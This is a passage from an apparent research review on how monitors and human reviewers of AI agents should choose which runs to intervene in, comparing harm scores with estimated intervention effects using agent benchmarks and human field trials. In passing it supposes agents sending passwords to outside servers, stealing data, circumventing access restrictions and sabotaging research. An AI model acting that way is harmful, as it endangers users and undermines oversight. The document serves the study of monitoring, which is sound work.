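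The controller estimates the chance that the description is wrong and the chances of success with and without a refresh. It acts only if an error and a failure are both likely enough and the expected benefit is more than twice the expected harm. On 75 new tasks under four conditions, it raised the success rate from 70.33% to 73.33% (95% interval for the gain: 0.67 to 5.67 points), with 11 rescues and 2 harms. It never acted when the description was correct.

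That gain is measured against never refreshing. A simpler detector that looked only for wrong descriptions, and acted about as often, gained 2 points with 6 rescues and no harms. The difference between the two methods is 1 point, with an interval from −0.67 to 2.67. Xiao and colleagues therefore show that selective refreshes can help, but not that predicting their effect works better than detecting wrong descriptions.

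### Difficult tasks and failing runs

An accurate failure predictor may be recognising difficult tasks rather than runs that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor ignores what happens during a run and gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9. Its AUROC is 0.90 over all 20 runs but 0.5 within each task, the same as guessing.

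Large benchmarks have the same problem because AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one. In the collections of repeated runs that the researchers studied, more than 99.93% of these pairs of runs came from different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only each task's past failure rate reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task. Monitors that read the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 among runs of the same task.

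The signal grew stronger later in a run, reaching about 0.60 after ten turns in one collection. Failures were also easier to detect in weaker agents. Among 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest, so such monitors may become less useful as agents improve.

The researchers also simulated a fixed token budget using recorded runs, without intervening in live ones. Stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved only if the monitor's within-task AUROC was at least 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Adding a real monitor to a good method of choosing tasks changed the total by between −4.2 and −0.6 tasks out of 250, which is consistent with no effect. Knowing which tasks were difficult helped far more, because the agent could use its tokens on tasks it was likely to solve.

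Task difficulty may explain part of the earlier results. Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic on new tasks but pooled runs from different tasks, so some of its AUROC of 0.94 could reflect difficulty. The cold restarts tested by Wang and colleagues also suggest that difficulty played a role. Restarting should have helped noticeably if their monitor had mainly caught unlucky runs of manageable tasks, but it added only 0.2 points. Their monitor had some protection against the influence of task difficulty, because its training included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. It also raised no alarms in the first 20 steps, when warning signals are weakest.

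A difficulty score can still help a developer decide which tasks to give an agent or send to a stronger model from the start. But like other harm scores, it can't show which difficult tasks the stronger model would solve.

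## Experiments with people: are the highest-risk cases the ones that gain most?

Charities, hospitals and companies also have to choose between helping the people at highest risk and helping the people who would gain most. Several have run randomised trials large enough to compare the two rules. Because these trials assign the intervention at random, researchers can later take the people each rule would have chosen and compare those who received the intervention with those who didn't. The difference in outcomes estimates what the rule would have achieved.

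### How benefit can vary with risk

The benefit of intervening may be proportional to risk, in which case selecting people by predicted harm and selecting them by predicted benefit choose the same people. It may instead be greatest at moderate risk, or drop among the people at highest risk because their problems are too advanced for intervention to help much.

The middling pattern appears when an intervention changes the odds of harm by the same factor for everyone. If p is the risk without the intervention, the odds are p/(1 − p). Dividing them by k gives:

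- effect = p − p/[p + k(1 − p)]

This effect is largest when p equals √k/(1 + √k). The table shows how many percentage points of risk the intervention removes:

| Odds divided by | At 5% risk | At 50% risk | At 95% risk | Risk with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 53% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 40.9 | 29.5 | 76% |
| 100 | 4.9 | 49.0 | 79.0 | 91% |

A weak intervention mostly helps people at intermediate risk. As the intervention gets stronger, the people who gain most are at increasingly high risk, and the gain becomes closer to proportional to risk.

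More of the same intervention wouldn't help cases that are too far gone. A stronger reminder may persuade a student who is undecided about applying for aid, but it won't do much for one who has already left college.

### Students who could go either way

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess) analyses trials of reminders at community colleges of the City University of New York. US students must renew their applications for federal aid every year. The 2017 trial covered 25,167 students who had not renewed by February. A random half received extra texts and emails, and the rest received only the college's usual emails. The extra reminders raised the share who filed by the June deadline from 37% to 43%.

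The researchers then asked how much of this gain the college could have kept by reminding only half the students:

| Half that receives reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file | Under a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Largest effects predicted by a causal forest | 68% |
| Most likely to file | Over two-thirds |
| Largest effects predicted from the probability of filing | 75% |

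A causal forest is a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides people into groups whose responses differ as much as possible, then averages the results. Its 95% interval runs from 60% to 77%, and the best rule's runs from 67% to 84%. Both clearly beat random choice, but the difference between them is less certain.

The best rule combined each student's predicted chance of filing without extra reminders with a single estimate of how much the reminders changed the odds. It therefore put students with middling probabilities first. The harm score contained most of the information the college needed, but ranking students from highest to lowest risk put them in the wrong order. Before the trial, one could have argued plausibly for starting with either the least likely or the most likely filers.

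These results fit the middling pattern, though the reminders also seem to have come too late for some students. Those who had dropped out before the reminders began responded much less than those still enrolled. The reminders still helped some of the dropouts, perhaps because students can leave and come back.

The order mattered little in this case because the college could remind everyone. Reminders are cheap, and the researchers found no sign that they discouraged anyone. The order in which people are helped matters more when each intervention uses scarce time or money.

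### High risk with little or no benefit

Companies often try to keep customers by contacting those most likely to leave. *Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested this practice in two field experiments. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to some of its renewal messages, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit.

Targeting customers by their predicted response instead of their risk of leaving reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some instances, targeting the customers most likely to leave caused more of them to leave.

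Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher (2016) found such a backlash in an earlier trial of a retention campaign at a South American phone company with about 65,000 customers. Of the customers the company contacted, 10% left, compared with 6% of the others. The campaign must therefore have driven away at least 4 in every 100 customers it reached, and more if it also persuaded some to stay. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* explains that contact can prompt people to reconsider a contract they would otherwise have kept.

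The 2018 results fit the too-far-gone pattern combined with backlash. Some customers had probably already decided to leave, and an offer pushed others to leave.

A trial of cash grants found a less extreme version of the pattern. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) used data from 653 villages in western Kenya. In randomly chosen villages, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty. Each grant was about three-quarters of a typical household's yearly spending. The analysis covered 4,749 eligible households, surveyed 9 to 31 months after the payments were due to begin.

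The researchers used 16 facts about each household, such as its size and main possessions, to predict how much it would consume per person without a grant and how much a grant would raise its total consumption. They then compared the most deprived half of the households with the half that would gain most. Only 26% of the households in one group were also in the other, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

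Without a grant, consumption per person was 45% lower in the most deprived half than in the half with the largest predicted gains. But a grant raised household consumption by $405 in the high-gain half and $247 in the most deprived half, after adjusting for local prices. For assets, the difference in gains was much smaller, and its 95% interval included zero.

Household size was by far the best predictor of the gain, perhaps because a large household can spare someone to start a business. The most deprived households averaged about three members and those with the largest gains about six, so the gain per person was roughly $83 in the first group and $67 in the second. By that measure, the poorest people gained at least as much. The rule based on effects looks better partly because each grant cost the same however many people shared it.

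In medicine, *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) combined two trials, with 10,672 participants, that randomly assigned patients to a systolic blood pressure target below 120 or below 140. It compared treating everyone whose systolic pressure was at least 130 with treating everyone for whom a causal forest predicted a benefit from the lower target.

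The lower target reduced the risk of cardiovascular disease by an average of 1.65 percentage points among patients chosen by blood pressure, and by 9.36 points among those chosen by predicted benefit. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) also reports similar results when a cardiovascular risk score was used instead of blood pressure.

These figures are averages per patient treated, and the two rules can select different numbers of patients, so the figures don't show which rule would prevent more disease with a fixed number of places. The 9.36-point reduction is surprisingly large. The larger of the two trials found that intensive treatment cut cardiovascular risk by about 25%, and at that rate a reduction of 9.36 points would require a risk of 37% without intensive treatment. The selected patients may respond much better than average, or the estimate may be too high. Selecting patients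 with the largest predicted effects tends to include some whose predictions are large only by chance, a problem that Haushofer and colleagues call a "winner's curse".

The blood-pressure results don't clearly fit any of the three patterns. They do count against strict proportionality, under which a rule based on risk would have done much better. Benefit seems to have depended largely on characteristics that blood pressure and the risk score don't capture.

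### Where those in most need gained most

The strongest results in favour of targeting by risk also come from health and poverty programmes. In 2008, the US state of Oregon used a lottery to offer Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, to people on low incomes. The lottery let researchers estimate how the insurance affected different groups.

Inoue reports that, for depression, the people who gained most were older and already had extensive physical or mental health problems. Giving priority to the sickest would have done well on this outcome. The result fits with benefit rising with need, though it doesn't show that the two are strictly proportional. For blood pressure, the people who gained most had spent little or nothing on health care before the lottery. Who gained most from the same insurance in the same population therefore depended on the outcome.

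The Kenyan grants also improved food security among the most deprived households, which researchers measured by asking about problems such as skipped meals. The grants raised the food security index by 0.14 in the most deprived half and 0.12 in the half with the largest predicted gains. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.04 to 0.06, so choosing households by need may have worked as well on this measure as choosing them by predicted gain. The poorest households are the most likely to go without food and to spend extra money on it.

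When the outcome was the total value of food a household consumed, the grants again seemed to help the high-gain half more. They raised consumption by $131 in that half and by $73 in the most deprived half, but the interval for this difference also includes zero. The index works more like a per-person measure, whereas total consumption favours large households.

A cash programme in Niger offers a more direct test because it randomised the targeting method. Some villages chose recipients through community meetings, while others used a formula that predicted consumption from household characteristics. The formula was better at finding households with low consumption per person, and on some measures of welfare the grants did more for the households selected by formula. Haushofer and colleagues cite the study, by Premand and Schnitzer, as finding no trade-off between need and benefit. The study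 shows that targeting by need can beat a realistic alternative, but it didn't test targeting by predicted effects.

Mather Economics, a consultancy, reported a counterexample to Ascarza's results, though the evidence is weaker. It tested three offers for a large US publisher: an $18 charger, a $12 gift card and a $1 greeting card. Only the customers in the top 5% for risk of leaving responded significantly to all three. This is a company's account of its own work, and a significant result in one group doesn't prove that the offers had a larger effect on that group than on the others. Still, the test suggests that the customers most likely to leave can sometimes be persuaded to stay.

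### Passing over the worst off

Targeting the people who would benefit most may miss those in greatest need. In Kenya, households headed by widows and households with few working-age adults gained less financially from the grants. Targeting by effect would give these households fewer grants, even though the barriers that limit their gains may be the reason they are poor. Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting this way could deepen existing inequalities.

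One reply is to give more weight to gains for people who have less. If y is a household's consumption per person without a grant, Haushofer and colleagues' welfare function makes the value of helping it roughly:

- value = e^(−αy) × effect on household consumption

The parameter α sets the strength of the preference for helping the poor. Suppose one household consumes $200 less per person than another. When α is 0.001, which is close to a laboratory estimate from Nairobi of people's risk aversion, a dollar gained by the poorer household counts 1.2 times as much as a dollar gained by the other. When α is 0.015, it counts 20 times as much.

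With the lower value, the best half of households to choose includes 54% of the most deprived half and 68% of the half with the largest gains. With the higher value, those shares are 96% and 29%. The 2022 version of the analysis put the 96% figure at only 36%, and concluded that targeting by deprivation alone was generally unattractive even with highly redistributive preferences. The final version, published under the same title (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), makes an exception for extremely redistributive preferences.

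These weights let a programme combine need and benefit, but a trial can't determine how large they should be. Someone who thinks the worst off should be helped first, however much others would gain, will reject the calculation altogether.

Another reply is that the worst-off people who are passed over for one intervention may need a different one. Inoue argues that treating high-risk patients who don't respond can expose them to side effects without improving their health. Estimating effects would identify these patients, so doctors could look for a treatment that works. Athey, Keleher and Spiess likewise suggest using their results to design better help for students whom reminders don't help.

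This reply depends on someone providing the alternative. A programme that drops people who don't respond can improve its average results while leaving those people with nothing. The Kenyan households may have needed larger grants, longer support or help finding work, none of which the trial tested.

The fairness objection is therefore strongest when the worst off would gain something, but less than others would. The most deprived Kenyan households gained $247 in consumption, which they would have missed if the grants had gone to others. The objection is much weaker when the intervention would do nothing for the worst off, because giving them priority would then only appear to help.

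### From people to agents

The student results are a poor guide to blocking because a block doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If a block divides the odds of harm by 100 in every case, it reduces risk most where the initial risk is about 91%, and ranking cases by harm score will usually be close to the best order.

Written warnings are more like nudges because the agent has to interpret them and decide what to do. But the tendency for middle-risk cases to gain most may not matter much if serious harm is rare. When an intervention divides the odds of harm by 1.3, the absolute reduction in risk grows with the starting risk until that reaches 53%. If every case in the queue is below that level and responds in the same way, the highest-risk cases still gain most. The pattern matters for monitors of ordinary task failure, where many agent runs are more likely to fail than succeed.

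With agents, intervention may stop being useful much sooner than it does with people. The student reminders went out over about three months, and the deadline was a month after the last one. An agent can send a password to an outside server in seconds. For a monitor, the time left to act may therefore matter more than any counterpart to a student's motivation or a household's circumstances.

Backlash also has different causes in phone customers and agents. Customers left because contact made them reconsider, while an agent may fail because an interruption leaves its work half finished or uses up its remaining steps. A developer can't assume that intervening is most likely to backfire in the riskiest runs, as contact did with some of Ascarza's customers. In the agent experiments, many disruptions came from interrupting runs that were about to succeed.

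The fairness objection applies to the people an agent's actions affect, not to its runs. Suppose reviewers can't read a language that some users write in. Reviewing those users' sessions will prevent little harm, so ranking by effect will direct reviewers to other sessions, even if these users face the greatest danger. As with the Kenyan households, the low effect score reflects a barrier that could be removed. Here, the developer could hire reviewers who know the language.

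The trials with people also measured common outcomes, such as missing a deadline or leaving a phone company. If a harm occurs in one of every 10,000 agent runs, a trial as large as the 2017 student experiment would include only two or three cases, too few to show whether the riskiest runs gain most from review.

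## Whether the effect of intervening can be learned from available data

To rank cases by the effect of review, a developer has to estimate the chance of harm both with and without review, but an ordinary log shows only one outcome per case. Statisticians have several ways to compute an effect score from a combination of reviewed and unreviewed cases. These methods require the two groups to be comparable, and they can need a very large number of cases when harm is rare.

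### Building an effect score

Suppose a monitor flags 400 agent sessions, 200 with database commands and 200 with emails, and the developer sends a random half of each kind to review. The two-model method trains one model on the unreviewed sessions to predict harm without review, and another on the reviewed sessions to predict harm with it. The effect score is the first prediction minus the second. With only one feature, the type of session, each model's prediction is simply a rate:

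| | Harms in 100 unreviewed sessions | Harms in 100 reviewed sessions | Harm score | Effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database commands | 30 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Emails | 40 | 36 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Emails rank first by harm score, and database commands rank first by effect score.

Developers can use any standard prediction method for the two models. But each model learns to predict harm, not the difference that review makes. *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling* (Gutierrez and Gérardy, 2016) explains that both models can therefore predict well and still miss the weaker signal of that difference. The method can also go wrong if either group is too small, according to *Causal Predictive Optimization and Generation for Business AI* (2025). Monitoring data often have this problem because most sessions go unreviewed. The X-learner, a more elaborate method, works better when the groups differ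 greatly in size. It uses each model to estimate the missing outcome for the other group's cases, then learns the effect from the resulting differences.

Another option is to train a single model on all the sessions, with review as one of its inputs. *Heteroscedasticity-aware stratified sampling to improve uplift modeling* (2024) describes this method alongside the two-model one. The developer runs the model twice for each session, once as if a person had reviewed it and once as if nobody had, and takes the difference between the two predictions. The model learns from all the data, but its predictions may not depend on the review input, in which case every effect score is zero.

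A third method replaces each outcome with a number whose average equals the effect. Let Y be 1 if the session ended in harm and 0 if it didn't, and let v be the probability that a session of this kind goes to review. The new values are:

- unreviewed session: Y/(1 − v)
- reviewed session: −Y/v

In the example v is 0.5, so a harm counts +2 in an unreviewed session and −2 in a reviewed one. The average for database commands is (30 × 2 − 10 × 2)/200 = 0.20, as before. A single ordinary model can then learn the effect directly. The drawback is noise, because if only 5% of sessions go to review, each harm among them counts −20.

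When the outcome is either harm or no harm and half the cases go to review, a developer can use labels instead. The developer labels a session 1 if it was unreviewed and ended in harm, or if it was reviewed and ended without harm, and labels every other session 0. The effect is twice the share of 1s, minus 1. For database commands, that is 2 × 120/200 − 1, or 0.20 again. *Class flipping for uplift modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effect estimation* (2024) warns that this version is very sensitive to imbalance between harmful and harmless cases, but finds it highly competitive once the imbalance is corrected.

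Uplift trees divide cases into groups for which intervening has different effects, whereas ordinary decision trees separate harmful cases from harmless ones. An uplift tree can do this by choosing the split that makes the effects in the two groups differ most. In the example, splitting by type of session gives effects of 0.20 and 0.04. If splitting by time of day gave 0.12 in both groups, the tree would split by type. Testing many splits will turn up some that look good only by chance, so "honest" trees use half the data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects.

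No method is best everywhere. Gutierrez and Gérardy report that relabelling tends to beat the two-model method, but the two-model method did better in their own demonstration on 10,000 simulated customers. A good method also can't make up for too few cases. In the example, the gap of 0.16 between the two effects has a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.33, so even 400 sessions don't clearly show that review helps more with database commands.

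### What the log has to contain

Random assignment made the reviewed and unreviewed sessions comparable, but in an ordinary log, reviewers or the monitor chose which sessions to examine. *A Tutorial Introduction to Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation with Meta-learners* (Salditt, Eckes and Nestler, 2023) gives two conditions for estimating effects from such data. The log must record everything that influenced both which sessions were reviewed and how they turned out, and every kind of session must include some that were reviewed and some that were not.

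Suppose half of the database sessions ran on live servers and half on test servers, and reviewers concentrated on the live ones:

| | Harm probability, unreviewed | Harm probability, reviewed | Share reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live server | 0.50 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Test server | 0.10 | 0.04 | 10% |

Review lowers the risk of harm by 34 percentage points on live servers and 6 on test servers, or 20 on average. If the log doesn't record the type of server, the developer sees harm in 14.8% of reviewed sessions and 14.0% of unreviewed ones, and review appears useless. If the log does record it, the developer can estimate the effects correctly by comparing reviewed and unreviewed sessions on the same type of server. But if reviewers had examined every live session, there would be no unreviewed live sessions to compare, and the developer couldn't estimate the effect on live servers, where it is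 largest.

Monitoring systems tend to meet one condition but not the other. When software sends every case above a threshold to review, the developer knows why each case was chosen, but no case above the threshold goes unreviewed. When people pick cases from a queue, similar cases may get different treatment, but the log may not contain the reasons. Randomly exempting a small share of cases from the usual rule would meet both conditions for those cases.

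Some newer tools make the estimation easier. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* uses a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines a model of outcomes with a model of who receives the intervention and needs only one of the two to be right. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) describes neural networks that are trained once and can then estimate effects in new datasets. These tools can't account for a reason for review that nobody recorded.

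### When a harm score chooses better

Even with perfect random assignment, an effect is usually harder to estimate than a risk, because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. Suppose one group of cases has a 30% risk of harm and another has 20%, and review cuts the risk by a fifth in both. Review then lowers the risk by 6 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second, so the first group should rank higher on both risk and effect. With 500 reviewed and 500 unreviewed cases in each group, the estimated risks will be in the right order more than 99.9% of the time, but the estimated effects only about 71% of the time. Raising that 71% to 97.5% would take about 6,600 reviewed cases and as many unreviewed ones in each group.

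Fernández-Loría and Provost (2022) analyse this trade-off in *Causal Classification*. A harm score is a biased estimate of an intervention's effect because it leaves out what happens after the intervention. But the score is also precise, and the bias matters only if it changes who receives the intervention. They conclude that a decision-maker can sometimes choose recipients well without any data on how people respond to an intervention.

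Estimating harm more precisely doesn't help when the group at highest risk isn't the one that benefits most from review. In the earlier example, review cut the risk from 0.60 to 0.57 in Group A and from 0.20 to 0.04 in Group B. A harm score will rank Group A first however much data the developer collects. Ranking the groups by effects estimated from only 50 reviewed and 50 unreviewed runs in each would correctly put Group B first about 87% of the time.

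*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* applies similar reasoning to effects estimated from biased logs. Suppose review is worthwhile when its effect exceeds 0.05, and the true effect is 0.10. An estimate that is always 0.06 is far too low but leads to the right decision. An unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.10 leads to the wrong decision 31% of the time. If the bias were slightly larger and the estimate were always 0.04, the decision would always be wrong, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

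Bias can even improve decisions. Advertisers show ads to people who were likely to buy anyway, so their logs exaggerate the ads' effect on those people. If ads also work best on likely buyers, the exaggeration helps advertisers choose the right people. Monitoring logs probably have the opposite bias, as in the server example, because reviewers choose sessions that look dangerous. Results from advertising are therefore weak evidence that effects can be learned from a monitor's ordinary logs.

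The article uses data from Criteo, an advertising company, to illustrate the case for predicting outcomes. Criteo had shown ads to a random 85% of about 14 million users. A causal tree estimated the ad's effect on each user's chance of a "conversion", such as a purchase. An ordinary decision tree predicted conversions without the ad. It learned only from users who hadn't seen the ad, so it had less than a sixth as much training data. On users held back for testing, the ordinary tree did at least as well as the causal tree at choosing whom to target, whatever share of users the advertiser wanted to reach. The features that predicted conversions also predicted the ad's effect, and conversions had a much clearer signal than the effect did.

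The article gives three related conditions that favour predicting outcomes:

- Outcomes and effects are correlated.
- Outcomes are easier to estimate than effects.
- The predictions serve only to rank cases.

Monitoring usually meets the second condition, and a team with a fixed number of reviews meets the third. The first is met in some cases but not others, as the experiments with agents and people showed. According to the article itself, outcome models have performed poorly where interventions can backfire, as in customer retention.

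A developer can also train a model to choose the action directly, without estimating the size of the effect. This is a classification problem in which each mistake is weighted by how much worse it makes the outcome, so data isn't spent on refining effect sizes when the best action is already clear. In a Spotify project to build playlists that people would listen to for longer, this approach beat effect estimation even with more than half a billion observations.

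Trials outside advertising suggest that data are often too limited for effect scores to show an advantage. *Comparing Targeting Strategies* compared targeting by effect with targeting by risk in five randomised trials: grants to poor families in India, a job training programme, smaller school classes, licorice for sore throats after surgery, and acupuncture for headaches. When the scores used only features of each person, targeting by effect was clearly better in one trial, the study of class sizes. The job training results also favoured targeting by effect, but the intervals overlapped, and the other three trials showed no clear difference.

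Targeting by effect beat targeting by risk in all five trials only when the researchers let it use information about people's actual outcomes, which no real rule would have in advance. The result shows what much better estimates might achieve, so a developer shouldn't expect to match it. The researchers also biased the data by deleting up to 40% of the treated people with the largest estimated effects and up to 40% of the untreated people with the smallest. Even then, the effect rule that used outcome information produced at least as much total benefit as targeting by risk. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of large, detailed datasets, and that bias matters less. But their deletions don't reproduce the way reviewers pick dangerous sessions, so monitoring logs could be biased in more damaging ways.

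### How many cases a rare harm requires

Suppose harm occurs in 1 of every 1,000 unreviewed cases and review halves that rate. A developer runs a trial with n cases in each arm, one reviewed and one not. Let p₀ be the harm rate without review and p₁ the rate with it. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is:

- √{[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/n}

A two-sided test at the 5% level requires the observed difference to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that test (80% power), the true difference has to be a further 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₀ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

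- n = 2.80² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/(p₀ − p₁)²
- n = 7.84 × (0.000999 + 0.00049975)/0.0005²
- n ≈ 47,000

The trial therefore needs about 94,000 cases, but its result depends on only about 70 harms, with 47 in the unreviewed arm and 23 or 24 in the other. At $50 each, the reviews would cost about $2.35 million. The developer would also have to allow about 23 harms that review would have prevented. When review halves the rate of a rare harm, the number of cases needed per arm is roughly 47 divided by the harm rate without review, so a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases needs about 470,000 cases per arm.

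These sample sizes are only large enough to show that review works on average. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which raises the requirement to about 80,000 per arm. It also stresses that statistical power matters especially for finding differences between effects, which an effect score has to find.

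Suppose the cases fall into two equal groups, and review prevents three-quarters of the harm in one and a quarter in the other. Each group has half the cases, so its estimated effect has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of their variances, or four times that of the overall estimate. The difference is 0.0005, the same size as the average effect, so detecting it takes four times as many cases as detecting the average effect, or about 188,000 per arm at the 5% level. If the difference were half as large, the trial would need about 750,000 per arm. A useful effect score would usually have to distinguish more than two groups.

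A trial can be much smaller if it includes only cases that a monitor has flagged. If 10% of flagged cases end in harm and review halves that rate, the same formula gives about 430 cases per arm. The result applies only to flagged cases, but those are usually the cases a review team has to choose among. Severe harms may be rare even among flagged cases.

Another option is to measure something more common that tends to precede the harm. Medical trials use such substitutes when the real outcome takes years, and advertisers have found that visits to a brand's website predict purchases well. A developer might count attempts to get around access restrictions instead of data thefts. This works only if review affects both in a similar way. If reviewers catch clumsy attempts but miss skilful ones, the trial could show a large effect on attempts even though review prevents almost no thefts.

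### The cost of replay

Replay branching, which runs an agent from the same saved state with and without an intervention, requires fewer cases than a randomised trial because it compares each case with itself. Suppose again that review halves a harm of 1 in 1,000, that it never causes harm, and that replay is deterministic. The two branches will differ in 1 of every 2,000 cases. Replaying about 16,000 cases, compared with the 94,000 needed for the randomised trial, would give an 80% chance of finding at least six differences, which is enough for a significant result at the 5% level if all of them favour review.

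Zhang and colleagues found that running both branches took 2.08 times as long as letting the agent continue in ALFWorld, and 2.04 times as long in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science tasks. Getting back to the middle of a run by replaying it takes extra time. In one set, each of eight experiments had about 300 decision points and took 4 to 17 hours, mostly because of replaying. This time is spent during development, and the finished controller makes a decision in 1.4 milliseconds.

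A developer doesn't have to branch everywhere. In another ALFWorld experiment, the controller could let the agent continue, ask it to make a new plan, hand off to GPT-5.4 or quit. Trying both the new plan and the handoff at 240 training points required 480 added branches and reduced regret from 0.337 to 0.101. The researchers then tried smaller numbers of branches, chosen either at random or where the controller's predictions were most uncertain:

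| Share of added branches run | Gain kept, random choice | Gain kept, most uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 76% |
| 25% | 79% | 92% |

Branching only from runs that ended badly would keep the focus on rare harms and show how often intervening could have helped, but it would miss backlash in runs that ended well. It would also count chance recoveries as benefits of intervening if the agent behaves partly at random.

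Replay is least useful for some of the harms that matter most. A developer can't let an agent send real patients' records to strangers to see what a block would have prevented. A simulation can show that the message arrived, but not whether a real recipient would publish, sell or delete the records.

Outside systems also change between the original run and the replay. A website may show a different price, or a colleague may have edited the shared code. Zhang and colleagues discard any replay that departs from the original run. On the open internet, this rule could remove much of the data and leave mainly the runs that depended least on outside systems.

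Slow harms are also hard to study by replay. An ALFWorld run ends after 20 steps, but poisoned training data or sabotaged research may do damage months later. The developer would have to run both branches for months, or stop early and use a substitute outcome. Replay therefore works best for quick harms inside a system that the developer can copy, such as an agent deleting files or breaking a test database.

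### When the agent, the reviewer or the response changes

Developers often update agents, and each update can make an effect score outdated. With the two-model method, a new agent can make both models outdated, while a new reviewer or response requires retraining only the model of reviewed cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested a change of agent by training a controller on runs by Qwen2.5-7B and using it on runs by Llama-3.1-8B, and vice versa. The table shows the controller's regret with the agent it was trained on and with the other agent. The last column shows the regret from using a failure score that was also trained on the other agent:

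| | Controller, same agent | Controller, new agent | Failure score, new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.574 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.312 |
| GSM8K | 0.395 | 0.405 | 0.440 |
| HotpotQA | 0.358 | 0.337 | 0.464 |

The controller performed almost as well after the transfer and still beat the failure score on every benchmark. But this was a mild test, because both agents were small language models of similar size and the benchmarks and types of intervention stayed the same. The comparison also used only two to six pairings per benchmark, and the researchers couldn't rule out that repeated tasks helped the controller.

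Transfer between agents may also be unusually easy in ALFWorld. Its built-in planner takes over the task completely, so the chance of success depends on the state of the simulated household, not on which agent left it that way. After a warning or a rollback, the original agent continues, and agents can react differently. In the software experiments described earlier, the same kind of written advice helped a weaker agent and hurt a stronger one.

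Changing the response can also change which training label works best. The test that stopped ALFWorld's planner after two steps showed that a label based only on the handoff can do worse than the failure label when the handoff rarely finishes the task. When the planner instead took random steps 10% of the time, training on the utility of handing off still led to much lower regret than training on failure (0.124 against 0.609), though each version had only six runs. Zhang and colleagues trained new controllers for each version, so these results don't show whether a score learned before the change would still work after it.

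None of these experiments varied the human reviewer. A team of database specialists might prevent most harm in database sessions and very little in email sessions, while a team with different skills might do the opposite. Using an effect score learned from the first team would send the second team the wrong cases.

The randomised trial guidelines advise fixing the model version during a trial and treating the result as evidence about that particular set-up. This is hard when agents change quickly. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months. At that rate, even the smaller trial of 860 flagged cases would take more than four months, and the developer might have replaced the agent by then.

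A developer can limit the repeated work by keeping a general harm score and adjusting it with a small new experiment after each change, using the causal post-processing of Fernández-Loría and colleagues. With little new data, however, the safest adjustment is to rescale the scores while keeping their original order. A developer who changes agents often may therefore learn how much review helps on average, but not which cases it helps most.

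## How to test a monitor when intervening hides the outcome

When a review prevents a harm, the log shows a flagged case that ended safely, which is also what it shows after a false alarm. So a developer can't tell whether a monitor works just by comparing its alarms with what happened afterwards.

Suppose a monitor flags 100 of 1,000 cases, and 50 of the 100 would end in harm if nobody intervened. Review prevents 80% of those harms, so 10 still occur. Of the 900 unflagged cases, 18 (2%) end in harm. Alongside AUROC, the table shows precision, the share of flagged cases that end in harm, and recall, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flagged.

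| | Outcomes in the log | Outcomes without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Harms among 100 flagged cases | 10 | 50 |
| Harms among 900 unflagged cases | 18 | 18 |
| Precision | 10% | 50% |
| Recall | 10/28 = 36% | 50/68 = 74% |
| AUROC, with the flag as a two-value score | 0.63 | 0.84 |

The monitor looks worse as the reviewers get better at preventing harm. If they prevented all 50 harms, the monitor's precision and recall, as calculated from the log, would both be zero.

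As in the earlier example of live and test servers, the log is misleading about review. It shows harm in 10% of reviewed cases and 2% of unreviewed ones, which makes review look harmful, although review lowered the risk in flagged cases by 40 percentage points. Both harm scores and effect scores learned from such a log can therefore be wrong.

### Retraining on the log

Suppose the 100 flagged cases all involve database commands. Another 100 cases involve emails, and 12 of them end in harm. The other 6 harms occur in the remaining 800 cases. In the log, the harm rate is 10% for database commands and 12% for emails, so a monitor retrained on the log will rank emails first.

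If reviewers have time for 100 cases, they now read the emails and prevent about 10 of the 12 email harms. But all 50 harms from database commands occur, so the total number of harms rises from 28 to about 58. The new monitor has learned to rate database commands as fairly safe, but they were safe only because people reviewed them. The next log will show a harm rate of 50% for database commands and about 2% for emails. A developer who retrains only on the latest log could therefore alternate between a good monitor and a bad one.

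For reviewed cases, the log records only Y(1), the outcome with review. A score retrained on those outcomes will therefore flag cases that end in harm despite review or because of it and miss the preventable ones, with the largest error where review works best.

### Harm under no intervention

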